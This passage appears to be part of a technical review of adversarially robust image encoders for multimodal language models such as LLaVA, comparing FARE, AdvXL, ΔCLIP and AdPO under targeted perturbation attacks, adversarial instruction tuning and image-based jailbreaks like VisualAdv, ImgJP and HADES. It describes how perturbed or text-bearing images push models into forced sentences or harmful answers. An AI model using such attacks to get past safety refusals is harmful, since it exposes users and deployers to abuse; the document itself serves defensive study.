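LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L has both a different encoder and a language model trained to use it, so the retraining might explain some of its robustness. Another experiment by Malik and colleagues suggests that it explains little. They rebuilt LLaVA around FARE⁴ with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. This helped the language model use FARE's vectors on clean images, raising the COCO score from 108.7 in their main experiment to 117.3, but the score under the ensemble attack at 8/255 barely changed, from 17.9 to 18.0.

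The training budget doesn't explain the gap either. FARE⁴ and AdvXL's encoders were both trained at 4/255, but AdvXL's scored about 20 points higher on captions when tested at 8/255, twice that budget.

Malik and colleagues' view that having to imitate CLIP holds FARE back is less certain. FARE⁴ was trained on 1.28 million different images and the web-pretrained encoders on hundreds of millions or more, so the amount and variety of adversarial training alone could explain the gap. TeCoA would be a useful control because it is trained on the same images as FARE but does not have to preserve CLIP's embeddings. It was no more robust than FARE overall in the plug-in tests, but those used a connector trained for CLIP, and Malik and colleagues did not rebuild LLaVA around TeCoA.

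They also conclude that training on image-text pairs matters more than scale alone. Comparing AdvXL with AdvXLCLIP gives this some support. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 is far larger than AdvXLCLIP-L, but after its final stage on ImageNet class labels it is worse on both clean and attacked images. The gap is largest for reading text, where ViT-g/14 gets 22.6% of clean TextVQA questions right and AdvXLCLIP-L gets 39.0%. But the only encoder in the comparison that never trained on captions is the small ViT-B/16, which also had by far the least data. Separating the two factors would require adversarially training a large encoder on a web-scale set of images without captions.

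It is unclear which models the name AdvXLCLIP refers to, which makes these results hard to reproduce. Malik and colleagues describe the two encoders as publicly available versions of AdvXL that skipped the ImageNet stage, but the models in the AdvXL repository finished their training on ImageNet. The best match is ΔCLIP, which comes from the same research group, was trained only on web data, and has public weights in both sizes, L and H. This match is an inference, and the scores neither confirm it nor rule it out. On COCO at 8/255, LLaVA scored 76.4 with ΔCLIP's H/14 encoder in Wang and colleagues' test and 57.2 with AdvXLCLIP-H in Malik and colleagues' test. FARE⁴ also scored lower in the second test, 17.9 instead of 30.4, so a stronger attack there may explain the difference.

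### Are hidden attacks "no longer possible"?

In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues wrote in their abstract that stealthy attacks on users through manipulated images "are no longer possible" once FARE replaces CLIP. They based this on 150 attacks at 2/255 and 150 at 4/255, none of which succeeded. Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a budget of 8/255, using three target sentences, 25 COCO images and 10,000 iterations. They report that FARE⁴ resists targeted attacks only partially at the lower budgets, and that the attacks largely succeed at 8/255. Attacks on Sim-CLIP⁴ also succeeded in some cases. In one, LLaVA answered "Please reset your password" when shown an altered picture of a bowl of soup. The models built on AdvXLCLIP-L resisted the attacks and continued to describe the images.

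Wang and colleagues got a very different result for FARE⁴ at 8/255, where only one of their 60 attempts succeeded. Neither chance nor the choice of sentences can explain so large a difference. Two of the three sentences were the same in both studies, and in Wang and colleagues' test those two worked on only one image out of 20. A more important factor is probably that Wang and colleagues stopped after 5,000 iterations. The original CLIP encoder had also seemed to resist many attacks at 2/255 until Schlarmann and colleagues ran them for longer. Malik and colleagues also attacked a version of FARE⁴ retrained at 336 pixels, which gives the attacker more values to change.

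In Wang and colleagues' tests, robust encoders no longer protected the model reliably at 16/255. At that strength, 39 of 60 attempts succeeded against FARE⁴ and 33 against LLaVA with ΔCLIP. Only 16 succeeded against TeCoA⁴, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because it makes less use of the image. At 4/255, its captions under attack were the worst of the robust encoders.

How much this weakens the 2024 claim depends on what counts as stealthy. Schlarmann and colleagues estimated that an attentive user could already notice a perturbation of 4/255, so an attack that needs 8/255 is easier to spot. Wang and colleagues also observed that, at the same budget, perturbations made against robust models are more conspicuous than those made against CLIP. At 16/255, parts of the target text became visible in images made against versions of LLaVA that had themselves been trained on attacks.

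But this helps only if a user looks at the picture and knows what the original looked like. One of the six targets was a command to send an email, which is aimed at a language model acting as an agent. If the agent collects images from web pages by itself, nobody may ever see them, and the attacker can use whatever budget works. The 2024 result is best read as a limit on attacks at 4/255 that aim for an exact sentence. It does not cover larger budgets or attacks that only aim to produce a false description.

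### A weak encoder beside a strong one

Some multimodal models use two image encoders and give the language model the output of both. It would be convenient if a robust encoder could protect such a model while ordinary CLIP supplied the fine detail. Malik and colleagues tried several pairs in LLaVA. These are the CIDEr scores on COCO under a single APGD attack:

| Encoders in LLaVA | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
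|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 20.6 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 110.4 | 102.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 and CLIP | 125.9 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 10.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 117.9 | 69.6 | 61.1 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 and FARE⁴ | 116.8 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 49.3 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 and ViT-H/14 | 108.9 | 102.2 | 94.4 | 77.1 |

Each pair of encoders is about as robust as the weaker one. Adding CLIP to AdvXL's encoder raises the clean score by 15 points and lowers the score at 4/255 by 75. The pair of AdvXL encoders does slightly better than either alone, but not by enough to justify running two large networks.

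The reason is easiest to see with a linear connector. If a and b are the vectors from the two encoders, the language model receives

h = A·a + B·b

and an attack changes this by A·Δa + B·Δb. The robust encoder keeps Δb small. Nothing limits Δa, and the second term is too small to cancel the first. Suppose CLIP's vector contributes +3 to the evidence for "dog" over "cat" and the robust encoder's contributes +2. If the attack turns CLIP's contribution into −10 and only reduces the other to +1, the total goes from +5 to −9 and the model sees a cat.

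A language model could in principle learn to rely less on CLIP when the two encoders give conflicting information. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because CLIP's vectors are more informative on unaltered images. The clean scores suggest that the model learns to rely heavily on CLIP, since it captions almost exactly as well with AdvXL and CLIP together as with CLIP alone.

Every path from the pixels to the language model has to be robust, because an extra encoder for small print or fine detail can undo the protection of the main one.

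### Beyond LLaVA

All these white-box tests use LLaVA or OpenFlamingo, whose language models date from 2023 and have at most 9 billion parameters. Some of the findings should hold more widely, because even a more capable language model can't recover information that a frozen encoder has lost. It might detect a nonsensical description, but an attacker can choose a false description that is plausible.

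The scores don't carry over to models that use a different encoder. Many current open models use SigLIP, and a FARE encoder made from OpenAI's CLIP can't simply replace it because their vectors don't match. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that their loss can be applied to any model with an intermediate embedding layer, so a developer could make a robust SigLIP in the same way, but how robust it would be can't be determined from the CLIP results. Malik and colleagues use SigLIP only as one of the five networks for making transfer attacks.

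Attackers can't get gradients from a closed system, so transfer attacks are the more realistic threat, and white-box scores show roughly the worst case. Hiding the gradients helps a company only if its encoder is private. If it uses a public robust encoder unchanged, its system is only as robust as that encoder is in a white-box test.

Some multimodal models, such as Gemma-4 12B, have no separate image encoder to replace with a robust one. In these models, any robustness has to come from training the language model itself.

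## Should the language model be trained on attacks too?

Adversarial instruction tuning trains a multimodal language model to answer correctly when an attack has altered the image to cause a wrong answer. This makes the model somewhat more robust, mainly to attacks at 8/255 and above, if the image encoder is already robust. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the training does serious damage and adds no protection.

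### The loss and the weights it changes

In its second training stage, LLaVA learns from images paired with questions and reference answers. For an image x, a question q and an answer with the tokens y(1) to y(T), the loss is

L(θ; x, q, y) = −Σₜ log P( y(t) | earlier tokens, q, x )

Wang and colleagues, who trained ΔCLIP, introduced an adversarial version of this stage:

min over θ of the average of { max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, q, y) }

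For each image, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that makes the reference answer least likely. The trainer then updates the model to make that answer likely again. Suppose the answer is "A dog on a sofa" and the attack cuts the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.05. The loss for that word rises from 0.11 to 3.0, so the update concentrates on it. Because the attack's gradient passes through both the language model and the encoder, the attack favours perturbations that change the answer over ones that change only the encoder's output.

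The two groups that have tried this update different parts of the model. Malik and colleagues normally freeze the image encoder and train only the connector and the language model, using LoRA for the language model. They attack with three PGD steps at 4/255. Wang and colleagues also use LoRA, but they train the encoder too, at one twentieth of the normal learning rate. They trained one model with three steps at 4/255 and another with five steps at 8/255.

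### Δ²LLaVA

Wang and colleagues call their models Δ²LLaVA because the models are trained on attacks twice, in the encoder's pretraining and in instruction tuning. ΔLLaVA has the same ΔCLIP encoder but ordinary instruction tuning. The table compares the two kinds of model on COCO captions (CIDEr) and VQAv2 questions, under the two-stage attack from *Robust CLIP*. The superscript gives the attack budget used in instruction tuning.

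| Model | COCO, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Tuning at 4/255 gives a modest gain at both test budgets and a small loss on clean images. Tuning at 8/255 raises VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255 by 11.3 points, but it lowers the score on clean COCO images by 11.5 CIDEr points and makes captions worse at 4/255. On Flickr30k, the clean score falls from 80.0 to 66.0, while the score at 8/255 barely changes (44.6 to 45.0).

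The largest gain is on questions, where a model can do fairly well by guessing, rather than on captions. Training on damaged images may partly teach the language model to guess better when the image is of little use. Wang and colleagues don't report a test with blank or unrelated images, which would help settle this. They also updated the encoder, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the language model.

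The benefit of adversarial tuning is clearer when an attacker tries to force an exact sentence with a large perturbation. At 16/255, 33 of 60 attempts succeeded against ΔLLaVA, 12 against Δ²LLaVA⁴ and two against Δ²LLaVA⁸, both with the sentence about severe side effects after vaccination. At 8/255, only one attempt succeeded against ΔLLaVA, which left little room for improvement. Captions under these attacks were worse after adversarial tuning, with average CIDEr falling from 103.5 for ΔLLaVA to 91.3 for Δ²LLaVA⁴ and 94.5 for Δ²LLaVA⁸.

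### Attacks that begin to spell words

Wang and colleagues attacked a Δ²LLaVA model with images made to force it to output "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." At a perturbation limit of 16/255, they noticed fragments of that sentence in the images. The attack uses only the gradient and has no instruction to draw letters.

This is likely because LLaVA can read text in pictures, so writing a sentence into an image is one way to make the model repeat it. Much fainter patterns also work against ordinary CLIP. Adversarial training makes these patterns ineffective, leaving writing as one of the few methods that still affect the output. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found meaningful changes in attacks on other adversarially trained models.

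This is encouraging because a person can see the letters. But a weakness remains that more training of the same kind may not remove. An attacker who can visibly change the picture can print the sentence on it, and a model that ignored all printed text would be much less useful. Wang and colleagues suggest also training on images with misleading text, but they have not tried it. The evidence so far is a few example images, and they did not count how often legible text appears.

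### The failure with ordinary CLIP

Both groups failed when they trained only the language model on attacks and kept ordinary CLIP as the encoder, an approach that would have saved the compute needed to train a robust encoder. Wang and colleagues report only a "completely crashed model". Malik and colleagues give scores, averaged over two captioning datasets and four question answering datasets. The robust encoder in this table is AdvXLCLIP-L, and the attacked scores are for the two-stage ensemble attack at 8/255.

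| Encoder | Stages trained on attacks | Captioning, clean | Captioning, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| CLIP | Second | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| CLIP | Both | 60.8 | 0.0 | 38.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust | None | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust | Second | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Robust | Both | 89.3 | 42.0 | 48.8% | 30.7% |

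With CLIP as the vision encoder, training the language model on attacks nearly halves the clean captioning score and adds no robustness. It even makes the model weaker against the milder single APGD attack, lowering the average captioning score at 4/255 from 9.6 to 3.3.

Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to CLIP's fragile visual features, which they say let adversarial training destabilise the link between images and language. They don't spell out how, but a simple example shows what could go wrong when the encoder is frozen. Suppose an attack makes CLIP give a picture of a dog nearly the same patch vectors as a picture of a cat. The language model then receives nearly the same input for both pictures, but training requires it to answer "dog" for one and "cat" for the other. If the two cases are equally common, the best it can do is give each word a probability of about 0.5. It becomes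 less certain about real cats and still can't recognise the altered dogs.

One measurement supports part of this account. Malik and colleagues compared the vectors that reach the language model for clean and attacked versions of the same image. Their average cosine similarity was 0.53 with CLIP and about 0.95 with the robust encoder, which means the robust encoder gives the language model almost the same input for both versions. However, the 0.95 was measured after adversarial instruction tuning, which also trained the connector, so some of the similarity may be a result of the training rather than a condition for its success. The measurement also doesn't show that attacked images get vectors resembling those of other real images, which the argument requires.

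The frozen encoder can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues trained theirs and their attempt still failed. But a short round of instruction tuning at a learning rate of one twentieth may not have been enough to make CLIP robust.

Malik and colleagues call a robust visual representation a "strict prerequisite" for this kind of training. They tested only an encoder with practically no robustness and one among the most robust available. Repeating the training with FARE⁴ would show how much robustness the encoder needs. Malik and colleagues also did not try strengthening the attacks gradually during training, which might help avoid the collapse.

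### What a robust encoder makes possible

With the robust encoder, training the second stage on attacks adds 1.9 CIDEr points on captions and 4.3 percentage points on questions. The gain on questions is well outside the sampling error. It is about five points on VQAv2, VizWiz and OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image and guessing rarely helps, it is only two points. This resembles the pattern in Δ²LLaVA.

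The gains depend on the strength of the attack. Under single APGD at 4/255, the averages for captions and questions hardly change. Under the ensemble attack, COCO captions gain 3.9 points at 2/255 and 4.0 at 4/255.

Tuning probably lowers scores on clean captions by more than the table shows. Malik and colleagues report an average of 92.1 after tuning, but their scores for the two datasets, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8. If those scores are correct, the loss is 7.3 points instead of 4.0.

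Training with three PGD steps made the model more robust than training with one, but five steps gave no further gain. Under the ensemble attack, the model scored 42.1 on captions and 27.3% on questions with one step, 43.5 and 30.2% with three, and 42.7 and 29.8% with five. Training with one step takes half the compute of training with three and achieves about a quarter of the three-step gain on captions and a third on questions.

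### Which stage to attack, and whether to update the encoder

LLaVA's first stage trains only the connector, on captioned images. Attacking the images in both stages, rather than only in the second, lowers robustness on captions by 1.5 points and raises it on questions by 0.5, so the first-stage attacks aren't worth the extra compute. This is not surprising, because the second stage trains the connector again.

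Updating the encoder has a much larger effect. When Malik and colleagues let it change during the second stage, the captioning score under the ensemble attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, which is 6.4 points below the model with no adversarial instruction tuning. Clean performance rose slightly.

They conclude that the training must preserve the encoder's robust representations. Their detailed results suggest a more specific cause, which is that the encoder adapts to the weaker attacks used in instruction tuning. These are the results under single APGD, for models whose second stage was trained on attacks at 4/255:

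| Encoder during tuning | Captioning, 4/255 | Captioning, 8/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 81.2 | 65.3 | 57.5% | 46.5% |
| Updated | 79.4 | 59.3 | 59.9% | 43.3% |

With attacks at 4/255, the budget used in training, updating the encoder lowers caption scores slightly and improves VQAv2 scores. At 8/255, it lowers both. AdvXLCLIP-L is probably the smaller ΔCLIP. If so, its pretraining may have ended with attacks at 8/255, as the larger model's did, and further training at 4/255 could undo part of the effect.

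Updating the encoder need not be harmful. Δ²LLaVA⁴ was also trained at 4/255 with a changing encoder, yet it did better than ΔLLaVA at 8/255 on all four datasets. The low learning rate probably protected the encoder, but Wang and colleagues also used a larger encoder and did not compare their model with a frozen version. Freezing the encoder is the safer choice for anyone who can't test both options.

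### AdPO: training only the encoder, through a language model

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, take the opposite approach. They use a language model to train the encoder and leave the language model itself unchanged. The method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to prefer one answer over another. To save compute, it uses a small language model with 450 million parameters. Training has five steps:

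1. Attack an ImageNet image x with ten PGD steps at 2/255, pushing its embedding away from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. This is the attack that FARE uses. Call the result z.
2. Ask the small multimodal model to describe both images. The description of the clean image, w, is the preferred answer, and the description of the adversarial image, l, is the rejected one.
3. Update the encoder to make w more likely for the clean image and l less likely for the adversarial one.
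4. In the same update, make w more likely for the adversarial image too.
5. After two passes over ImageNet, put the encoder into the full-sized LLaVA without retraining anything else.

The loss for the third step is

L(preference) = −log σ( β log [ P(w | x) / P₀(w | x) ] − β log [ P(l | z) / P₀(l | z) ] )

where P is the model in training, P₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, β is 0.1 and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). At the start P equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the model moves towards w and away from l. But a model could lower it by replacing one wrong description of the adversarial image with another. The fourth step therefore adds

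L(adversarial) = −Σₜ sg(p(t)) log p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of the t-th token of w given the adversarial image, and sg again means that training treats the value as a constant. The ordinary loss, −log p(t), has a gradient proportional to 1/p(t), so a token with a probability of 0.01 can dominate the update. Multiplying by p(t) cancels that factor. In an ablation whose AdPO figures match those for VQAv2 at 2/255, using the ordinary loss instead lowered robust accuracy from 52.3% to 41.1% and clean accuracy from 73.6% to 70.0%.

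AdPO starts from ordinary CLIP and does not collapse. Even the version without the preference loss, which Liu and colleagues call direct adversarial training, reached 42.2% under attack and 66.3% on clean images. Adversarial training through a language model therefore doesn't always need to start with a robust encoder. It can work if the encoder is trained too, at least when the attack targets the encoder and there are far more images than instruction tuning usually provides.

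In LLaVA, the reported gains over FARE² are large:

| Encoder | COCO, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6% | 52.3% | 37.6% |

One weakness of the comparison is that Liu and colleagues probably copied their figures for CLIP and FARE² from *Robust CLIP*. The figures match to the last decimal, although Liu and colleagues say they chose 500 test images at random. If they did copy them, AdPO may have been tested on different images and with a weaker attack. Their results for larger budgets also look odd. AdPO's score on COCO falls 21 points between 2/255 and 4/255, but only five more between 4/255 and 8/255, to 42.5.

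Under Malik and colleagues' ensemble attack, AdPO was more robust than FARE⁴ but far less robust than the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L. Malik and colleagues attribute this, as they did with FARE, to the need to stay compatible with CLIP. AdPO has no term that keeps embeddings close to CLIP's, but its frozen connector and language model have much the same effect because they can only interpret vectors similar to those they were trained on. ImageNet's lack of variety could explain the result equally well.

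In Liu and colleagues' main test, none of 100 attempts to force a chosen sentence at 4/255 succeeded against AdPO. However, they found that attacks could succeed when the target sentence was close to the truth. In one case, the model described people walking down a busy street as "playing" on it, and in another it called a frisbee a plate. A test that uses only far-fetched sentences would miss such attacks, which are also harder for a user to notice.

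Liu and colleagues also applied their method, AdPO, to newer models with other encoders. On attacked COCO images, AdPO scored 78.3 to FARE's 61.8 with Qwen2.5-VL, and 79.3 to FARE's 60.5 with InternVL3.5. AdPO kept the original scores on clean images for both models. Liu and colleagues do not state the attack budget for these tests, but the results suggest that training through a language model is useful beyond CLIP.

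### Is it worth the compute?

Wang and colleagues trained Δ²LLaVA⁸ on 32 A5000 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 48 GPU-days. That is far less than the roughly 1,000 chip-days for ΔCLIP, even allowing for the different hardware. Training with five attack steps takes about six times as much compute as ordinary tuning, which would have taken about eight GPU-days.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the caption-based method DAFT, consider it impractical to train a whole multimodal model on attacks from scratch because of the compute and data required. Instruction tuning needs much less of both because it starts from already trained parts, but a developer has to repeat it for every new language model. A robust encoder, including one trained with AdPO, can be reused as long as the new model was built for the original encoder's vectors. Training with AdPO takes more compute than training with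 FARE, since AdPO has to generate two descriptions of every image and compute gradients through the small language model.

In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the robust encoder accounts for about 95% of the total gain on captions under the ensemble attack, and for 86% on questions. Adversarial instruction tuning adds the rest. Robust encoders are publicly available, so a developer should adopt one first. Adversarial tuning is worth adding if the model will face perturbations of 8/255 or more, no one will be looking at the images, and some loss of accuracy on ordinary images is acceptable.

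## Do robust encoders stop image-based jailbreaks?

A robust encoder makes image-based jailbreaks less effective, but it can't make a language model refuse requests it would answer without an attack. In a 2024 test of LLaVA-1.5 with 40 harmful prompts, an attack at 64/255 raised the number of harmful answers from 12 to 36 with ordinary CLIP, and from 13 to 23 with FARE⁴. In a later test at 128/255, FARE⁴ gave no protection. Other jailbreaks print the request in the picture or use only text, so they don't depend on misleading the encoder.

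### How an image can weaken a refusal

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse some requests, such as questions about building a bomb. The model writes one token at a time, so its first few words, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", often determine whether it refuses or answers. LLaVA's visual tokens are in the same sequence as the user's words and influence every prediction, so a perturbed image can make the model more likely to comply.

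One such image can work with many different requests. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) describes two attacks of this kind. VisualAdv uses 66 derogatory sentences to find an image that makes abusive text more likely. ImgJP searches for an image that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing to the request.

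A simple model shows what a robust encoder can change. Suppose that

log-odds of complying = b + s

where b depends on the request and the language model, and s is the push from the image. The numbers below are invented. They assume that an attack achieves s = 3 with ordinary CLIP and s = 0.5 with a robust encoder.

| Request | No attack | Attack, ordinary CLIP | Attack, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
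| Usually answered (b = 1) | 73% | 98% | 82% |
| Usually refused (b = −2.2) | 10% | 69% | 15% |
| Almost always refused (b = −5) | 0.7% | 12% | 1.1% |

The robust encoder helps most with requests that the model usually refuses. It helps little with those in the top row, because it reduces s without changing b.

### Why the budgets are so large

FARE⁴ was trained on perturbations of up to 4/255, but jailbreak tests use 16/255 to 128/255. An attacker who wants to deceive a user with a false caption needs a picture that looks innocent. In a jailbreak, the attacker is often the user, who supplies both the picture and the harmful request. The picture doesn't have to fool anyone else, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. VisualAdv can even start from random noise, with no limit on the perturbation size.

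No useful encoder could be fully robust at 128/255. Changing each pixel value by up to 128 can turn a plain grey image, with every value at 128, into any other picture. An encoder whose output stayed nearly constant under such changes would give nearly the same output for every picture. Against changes this large, an encoder can make the attacker's search harder, but the language model has to be able to refuse, whatever the picture shows.

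### The 2024 test with 40 prompts

Schlarmann and colleagues ran VisualAdv against LLaVA-1.5 with three different encoders, computing a new attack image for each encoder and budget. They then gave the model each image together with 40 harmful prompts. These are the numbers of prompts that received a harmful answer:

| Budget | CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
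| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

At 16/255, four times the perturbation budget used in training, the attack doubles the number of harmful answers with CLIP and adds only two with FARE. At 64/255, it adds 24 with CLIP and 10 with FARE. TeCoA does about as well as FARE, although it was clearly worse at captioning, so preserving CLIP's original embeddings doesn't seem to matter much for resisting jailbreaks.

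The first row shows that LLaVA answers about a third of the harmful prompts with unaltered images, and changing the encoder makes no clear difference. Even a perfectly robust encoder would therefore reduce the number of harmful answers under attack to about 13, not zero. With FARE, LLaVA gives 13 harmful answers without an attack. Eight of these are disinformation, out of 13 prompts of that type, so users can often get such text from this model just by asking.

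The attack's effect depended heavily on the type of request. With CLIP at 16/255, harmful answers to prompts asking for attacks on people's identity rose from four to ten out of 11, while those to prompts about crime rose only from one to two out of 13. At 64/255, the crime count reached nine. The identity prompts were probably affected first because VisualAdv's derogatory sentences target particular groups of people. With FARE, only two crime prompts got harmful answers even at 64/255, but the identity count rose from three to nine, accounting for six of the ten harmful answers the attack added.

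Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, since researchers are still improving jailbreak attacks. The warning is reasonable because their targeted attacks on captions succeeded far more often when the search ran longer. The jailbreak test also uses only one attack image for each setting, so all 40 answers depend on how well one search went. A difference of one or two prompts is not meaningful here, but the gap between 36 and 23 is large enough to take seriously.

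### The 2026 test with about 1,200 prompts

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues published a much larger white-box test of VisualAdv. They used about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset meant to draw toxic text out of language models, and scored the answers with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. The table counts answers that scored above 0.5 on at least one kind of toxicity. AdvXLCLIP-L is the encoder adversarially pretrained on web data, and the last row adds instruction tuning on adversarial images.

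| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, FARE cuts the number of toxic answers by about half, and the adversarially tuned model cuts it by about two thirds. At 128/255, FARE's count more than doubles and exceeds that of undefended CLIP, while the tuned model's stays at 261. Most of the tuned model's reduction comes from its web-pretrained encoder, since adversarial instruction tuning removes only 10 to 21 toxic answers at each budget.

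The table has no row for unaltered images, so we can't tell how many of these answers the attack caused. Some of the prompts would probably lead to toxic text with any picture. The attack at 16/255 would have added almost nothing if the tuned model gave 190 toxic answers without it, but nearly 150 if the model gave 50. The 2024 test is much smaller but includes this baseline.

The two tests also measure different things. Detoxify detects abusive language rather than compliance with dangerous requests, so it could rate a calm, accurate answer to a question about explosives as harmless and a rude but uninformative reply as toxic. The 2026 counts are therefore better evidence about abusive text than about jailbreaks in general.

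### Is FARE worse than no defence at 128/255?

FARE's training gives no reason to expect protection at 128/255, which is 32 times its training budget. It is more surprising that FARE does worse than ordinary CLIP. One possible explanation, which Malik and colleagues did not test, is that adversarial training makes an encoder's gradients smoother and easier to follow. That might help an attacker who can change the image almost without limit, though not one who has to stay close to the original.

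Chance in the attack could also explain part of the gap between FARE and CLIP at 128/255, which is only 85. CLIP's count falls from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255. Every image allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255, so a perfect search would do at least as well with the larger budget. The drop of 70 shows that the search sometimes misses strong attack images, and a second search on CLIP might have found one that closed the gap.

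A more serious problem is that two papers report the same VisualAdv counts at different budgets. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reported 503 toxic answers for CLIP, 299 for FARE⁴ and 422 for Sim-CLIP⁴ at 128/255. The 2026 table gives the same counts at 64/255, and the counts for separate categories such as insults and threats match as well. At least one paper must have the wrong budget. If the 2025 label is right, FARE had 299 toxic answers at 128/255 in one test and 626 in another.

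The duplication also affects the web-pretrained encoder. The 2026 table lists 272 for AdvXLCLIP-L at 64/255. This figure and its breakdown by category match the 2025 result for AdvXL's ViT-H/14, a different and larger encoder. AdvXLCLIP-L's results at the other two budgets don't appear in the 2025 table, so the duplication doesn't affect them.

In the 2025 results, LLaVA gave 272 toxic answers with AdvXL's ViT-H/14 but only 137 with its ViT-g/14, although the two encoders had similar training and similar robustness on captions. The larger encoder, ViT-g/14, may be twice as good at resisting jailbreaks, but an unlucky search by the attacker could produce the same gap.

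The disputed row shows that protection at 16/255 is little evidence of protection at 128/255, but one row is not enough to conclude that FARE makes a model more dangerous. The obvious way to settle that question is to repeat the attack several times at each budget and report the strongest image found.

### Sim-CLIP+

Hossain and Imteaj built Sim-CLIP+ specifically to defend against jailbreaks based on pixel perturbations. It uses the same loss as their earlier Sim-CLIP. They put the encoder into two versions of LLaVA, one with Vicuna 7B and one with Llama 2 13B, without retraining the rest of either model.

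They compared it with FARE and with JailGuard, a defence that alters the input in several ways and checks whether the model's responses vary. Besides ImgJP at 16/255, they tested HADES, which puts harmful text into the image, adds a related harmful picture and perturbs the pixels. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack and language model | CLIP | CLIP with JailGuard | FARE⁴ | Sim-CLIP+⁴ |
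|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, Vicuna | 34.0% | 26.0% | 24.0% | 19.3% |
| ImgJP, Llama 2 | 28.0% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| HADES (violence), Vicuna | 96.0% | 71.3% | 77.0% | 72.3% |
| HADES (violence), Llama 2 | 84.0% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 64.1% |
| HADES (toxicity), Vicuna | 92.0% | 73.1% | 74.3% | 74.0% |
| HADES (toxicity), Llama 2 | 82.0% | 61.0% | 76.3% | 73.3% |

Sim-CLIP+ reduces ImgJP's success rate by almost half. It beats FARE by three to five percentage points, but the test had only 25 prompts, so each prompt accounts for four points.

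Hossain and Imteaj computed the ImgJP and HADES images on another multimodal model, MiniGPT-4, so these were transfer attacks, which robust encoders had already resisted well in captioning tests. Results were less encouraging in white-box tests by Malik and colleagues. The related Sim-CLIP⁴ gave fewer toxic answers than FARE at 16/255 and 128/255 but many more at 64/255, so neither encoder is consistently safer.

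Hossain and Imteaj also say their training works partly by "effectively obfuscating gradients". They mean this as an advantage, but a defence that depends on obfuscated gradients can look stronger than it is until someone tests it with an adaptive attack.

They also tested VisualAdv with 100 prompts. At 128/255, the share of toxic outputs in LLaVA with Llama 2, averaged over several categories, was 30.4% with CLIP, 15.2% with FARE and 14.2% with Sim-CLIP+. At 16/255, FARE (21.0%) was no better than CLIP (20.8%), while Sim-CLIP+ scored 14.1%. Small differences in the table behind these averages are not reliable, because the table contains an error. For CLIP at 16/255, it lists 48% of outputs as toxic but only 43% as having any of the harmful attributes, which is impossible because toxicity is one of them.

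### Requests that anyone can read in the picture

Adversarial training trains an encoder to ignore small changes that don't alter what a picture shows. Printed words are part of what a picture shows, so if someone writes a harmful request in large letters on a white background, a good encoder should pass on the words. A more accurate encoder will do this more reliably. The language model then has to recognise the request as harmful and refuse it.

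HADES moves the harmful part of a request out of the user's text and into the image. A model that would refuse the request as text may not refuse it in this form. HADES attacks still succeeded 64% to 74% of the time with Sim-CLIP+ and 74% to 77% of the time with FARE.

The 2025 tests by Malik and colleagues isolate the legible part better, because they used a version of HADES that needs no access to the target model's gradients. It combines printed text with a generated harmful picture. They tried 600 harmful instructions in four categories and had another language model, Beaver-7B, judge the answers. The table compares the average success rates with clean accuracy on the text-reading test TextVQA:

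| Encoder in LLaVA | HADES success | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.4% | 44.1% |
| FARE⁴ | 55.9% | 33.4% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 55.8% | 24.9% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 48.1% | 24.3% |
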